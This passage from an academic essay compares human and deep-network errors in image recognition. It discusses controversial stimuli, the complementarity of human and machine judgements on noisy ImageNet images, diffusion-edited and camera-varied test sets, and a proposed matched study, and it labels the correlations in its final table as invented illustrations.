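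Distorted images can show the effect of each change to an image, but not if researchers average the results across changes. Bowers and colleagues criticise Brain-Score for averaging in this way over the 17 image sets it includes from model-vs-human. Researchers can also run a controlled experiment with natural photographs, for example by comparing upright and overturned chairs in ObjectNet.

Others defend a broader approach. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) holds that a successful model must account for both hypothesis-driven experiments and observational data. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that networks let psychologists study the full range of human cognition while still attending to individual phenomena. Both points are consistent with the example of the clocks. A network that predicts responses to varied photographs and passes controlled tests has more support than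 one that does only one of these.

Bowers and colleagues ask for severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in some relevant way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives an example in which people and a network both learn to classify objects. When an object's upper and lower parts swap places, people change their answer and the network doesn't. A severe test needn't involve heavy distortion. Even strong blur might never expose this difference, because it leaves the parts in the same order.

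### Images designed to make models disagree

Most models give the same answer to most ordinary photographs, so these reveal little about which model is more like people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore generate images on which two models disagree. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels until model A detects one class, $y_a$, and model B another, $y_b$. The score to maximise is

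$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(y_a \mid x),\ 1-p_A(y_b \mid x),\ p_B(y_b \mid x),\ 1-p_B(y_a \mid x)\,\},$$

where $p_A(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability that model A assigns to class $y_a$ for image $x$. Suppose A gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "horse" 0.05, while B gives "cat" 0.10 and "horse" 0.80. The four values are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. The researchers treated images with a score of at least 0.75 as controversial.

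Participants then rated how likely each class was to be present in each image, and the researchers correlated each model's probabilities with these ratings. Since the two models disagree, a person's rating must count against at least one of them, and no one has to decide on a correct label.

| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | 7 |
| Participants | 30 | 60, in two groups |
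| Controversial images per participant | 720 | 420 |
| Natural images per participant | 100 | 60 |
| Best model overall | A generative model | A model trained both to classify and to model images |
| Better on natural images alone | Ordinary classifiers | A classifier first trained on ImageNet |

The ranking therefore depended on the images, even though the models and participants were the same. About 88% of the images were controversial, so the overall result mostly reflects performance on these. With mostly natural images, a different model might have come first. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' average rating did.

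Controversial images are very good at revealing differences between models, but they don't show how often those differences matter. Many of the images generated from two ordinary classifiers didn't look like any of the classes to people. Such images are evidence against both models, but they don't show which is closer to human vision on ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues say natural images will remain a necessary benchmark, and suggest that researchers could also search for natural images on which models disagree.

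### Judging a system on what it will meet

The best practical argument for natural images is that they can reveal mistakes a system would make in use. A robot that tidies rooms needs to recognise an overturned chair, while a mistake on an image it will never see does no harm. But natural images aren't necessarily typical of what a system will meet. ImageNet-A contains only natural photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and no camera would produce such a selection. A security camera may constantly produce noisy and compressed pictures, which computed noise may imitate better than clear photographs from Flickr would.

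A system can also do well on natural images by relying on a pattern that won't hold in other images. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network would do well on any test set with the same pattern, but might mistake a lion for a pet if a tourist photographed it with a phone. Researchers would have to vary the camera independently of the animal to discover that the network relies on the camera.

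A developer should choose test images that resemble the intended use, whether or not a computer has altered them. If the system fails, controlled changes to the images can help find the cause. This advice doesn't settle which images to use for comparing models with human vision, because people see all kinds of images, including blurred ones.

### Combining people and models on noisy images

A person and a model may correct each other's mistakes. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for this. The two must make different errors, and each must be more accurate when more confident.

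In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-16H, a set of 4,800 images in 16 broad classes. Every image contains phase noise at one of four levels. People chose a class for each image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers trained well-known convolutional networks on the noisy images to varying degrees.

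In this study, a person and a network are complementary when together they are more accurate than either two people or two networks. To explain when this happens, the researchers assume that each system has a hidden score for every label, and estimate how strongly two systems' scores correlate after accounting for the true label. At the lowest noise level, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Pairs of a person and a network did well, especially at high noise, although a person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, didn't always beat two people.

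Let $h$ and $m$ be how clearly a person's and a network's scores separate the true label from the others. If both scores are equally variable, the strengths of a mixed pair and of two people are

$$r_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{h^2+m^2-2\rho_{HM}\,hm}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}, \qquad r_{HH} = h\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{HH}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within the pair. Two networks follow the second formula with $m$ in place of $h$. A higher $r$ means greater accuracy. If people and networks are equally good, the mixed pair wins exactly when its correlation is the lowest of the three.

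If the person and the network differ in accuracy, the mixed pair can still outperform both a pair of people and a pair of networks, as long as the difference is not too large. Steyvers and colleagues use correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for pairs of people and 0.71 for pairs of networks in their theoretical prediction. With these values, the mixed pair does best if $m$ is between about 0.79 and 1.39 times $h$. For a person who is right on 90% of images with 16 classes, this means a network accuracy of roughly 76% to 99%.

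### Would the benefit carry over to undistorted images?

The same result would hold on undistorted photographs only if the errors of a person and a model were still less correlated than those of two people or two models. Phase noise may exaggerate this difference because it may lead a network to overuse a few labels, as ResNet-152 did, and people have no reason to do the same. Training on noisy images should reduce the problem but may not remove it. On clear photographs, more of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pictures and faulty labels, which could mislead a person and a model in the same way.

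Accuracy is less of an obstacle. On clear photographs in 16 classes, people and the older networks are each right about 96% of the time. If the correlations stayed the same, a mixed pair would still do better as long as the network's accuracy was between about 86% and 99.8%. But there would be few errors to correct, so the benefit would be small in absolute terms.

The person's and the network's confidence would also have to remain informative. Suppose a network gives "crate" a probability of 0.95 for an overturned chair, while a person is fairly sure that it is a chair. A rule fitted to typical photographs might choose the network's answer. Adjusting the network's confidence on noisy images doesn't guarantee that its confidence will be sensible for objects in unusual poses.

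Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, provide some evidence that the benefit carries over. They use only the person's label, without a confidence rating. If the person answers $i$, the combined probability of class $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{\varphi_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\,m_k}.$$

Here $m_j$ is the network's probability for class $j$, corrected for overconfidence, and $\varphi_{ij}$ is how often people answer $i$ when the truth is $j$. In one example, a person mistook a bear for a dog, while the network's corrected probability for "bear" was 0.78. Combining the two gave "bear" a probability of 0.74, so the final answer was still correct.

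| Images | Person's error | Network's error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, phase noise | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

Combining a person's answers with a network's removed about 38% of the person's errors on unaltered photographs and 34% on noisy ones, so the benefit is not limited to phase noise. But this test was easier than the one by Steyvers and colleagues, because the combination had to beat only a single person and a single network, rather than a pair of people or a pair of networks. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, and the network had trained on pictures from the same collection. Whether the result holds for full-size photographs of objects in unusual poses is still unknown.

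### Controlled changes to realistic images

Some designs keep a realistic scene and still let researchers change one factor at a time. David Brainard, who studies how people see the colour of objects, recommended physically accurate computer graphics at the 2016 symposium. A researcher can change the lamp or the surface of an object and the program computes the resulting image, whereas a filter changes the finished image without regard to what is in it. Ollikka and colleagues took a similar approach when they rendered objects in unusual poses, though without a background.

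ImageNet-ES, a test set from 2024, varies images with a real camera instead of computed distortions. It contains about 202,000 new pictures of existing photographs displayed on a screen, taken under different lighting and camera settings. Models trained on these changes as well as the usual computed distortions did better on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. Choosing better camera settings also raised accuracy considerably without a larger model, which is useful to developers because changing a camera's exposure is often easier than retraining a network. However, photographing a screen doesn't change an object's pose or surroundings, so ImageNet-ES covers only natural changes in light and camera settings.

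Researchers can also use diffusion models to change the surroundings in a photograph. Unlike a new photograph, the edited version still shows the same object. ImageNet-E (2023) used a diffusion model to edit ImageNet photographs, varying the background or the object's size, position or direction. Even small changes to the background lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average.

The editing is the weak point, because a diffusion model may alter the chair's legs while it replaces the floor, or leave faint traces that affect a classifier but people don't notice. Researchers could control for this by having the diffusion model reproduce the original background, which would show how much the editing itself lowers accuracy. People would also need to check that the object is still recognisable. To compare the classifier's errors with human errors, researchers would need several people's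 answers to each edited image.

### A fair comparison

Nobody has yet compared errors on distorted and natural images under matched conditions. A workable study would use three distortions, such as blur, noise and fog, and three natural sets, such as unusual poses, unusual backgrounds and photographs from a new source. Each set would contain 1,000 full-size photographs from the same 16 classes, with checked labels. Several natural sets are necessary because a single set might be atypical, as ImageNet-A is.

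The same ten people would label every image, and every image would be shown for the same short time. That makes 60,000 trials, fewer than in model-vs-human. Each person would complete 6,000 trials over several sessions, which is demanding but far fewer than some participants completed in the study by Rajalingham and colleagues.

Researchers would choose the distortion strengths and natural photographs so that people are right about 75% of the time on every set. Xu and colleagues' difficulty scale would work for both kinds of image. The sets should also contain similar numbers of easy, medium and hard images, because sets with the same average accuracy can differ in EC between people. Suppose that in one set everyone recognises the same three quarters of the images and nobody recognises the rest, while in another each person has an independent 75% chance of recognising each image. EC between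 people would be 1 in the first set and 0 in the second. A separate group of people should rate the difficulty, because if the test participants did it, chance errors in their answers would affect both the choice of images and the results.

About 30 models of different designs and training would then label the same images. For each model $m$ and image set $s$, the researchers would calculate

$$R_{m,s} = \frac{\text{average EC between } m \text{ and each person on } s}{\text{average EC between pairs of people on } s},$$

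and the same ratio for MA. They would repeat the calculation on resampled images and participants to obtain intervals. If EC between two people is 0.4 and each is right on 75% of images, they share about 137 errors per set. That is enough for a useful MA, with a margin of roughly 0.1 for a single pair.

Unequal accuracy would still limit the EC that some models can reach. When people are 75% accurate, a model can reach an EC of 0.4 only if its own accuracy is between about 43% and 92%. Some of the strongest current models would probably exceed 92% on natural photographs that people see only briefly. For these models, the researchers should report the highest EC that each model's accuracy allows alongside the ratio, and interpret a low ratio with caution.

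### Results for and against distorted images as a stand-in

The most important result would be whether the models with the most human-like errors on distorted images also have the most human-like errors on natural ones. The natural sets should also be compared with each other, because we shouldn't expect a distorted set to predict a natural set better than another natural set does. The correlations below are invented to show how the results could turn out.

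| Correlation of $R$ between two natural sets | Correlation of $R$ between distorted and natural sets | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Distorted images are a good stand-in for ranking models |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Distorted images miss something that the natural sets share |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | No single set represents the others, whether distorted or natural |

With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.90, and a correlation of 0.3 would have one of about −0.07 to 0.60. So 30 models would be barely enough to tell these two correlations apart. More would be better, because related models tend to make similar errors and so aren't independent.

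A high correlation would be much weaker evidence if it disappeared after adjusting for each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. EC and MA should also lead to the same conclusion. If only EC carried over from distorted to natural images, distorted images couldn't replace natural ones in comparisons of wrong answers.

The size of the ratios matters as well. If models averaged 0.6 on distorted images and 0.9 on natural ones but ranked in the same order on both, distorted images would still be good for choosing the most human-like model, but they would greatly exaggerate how far models are from people on natural photographs.
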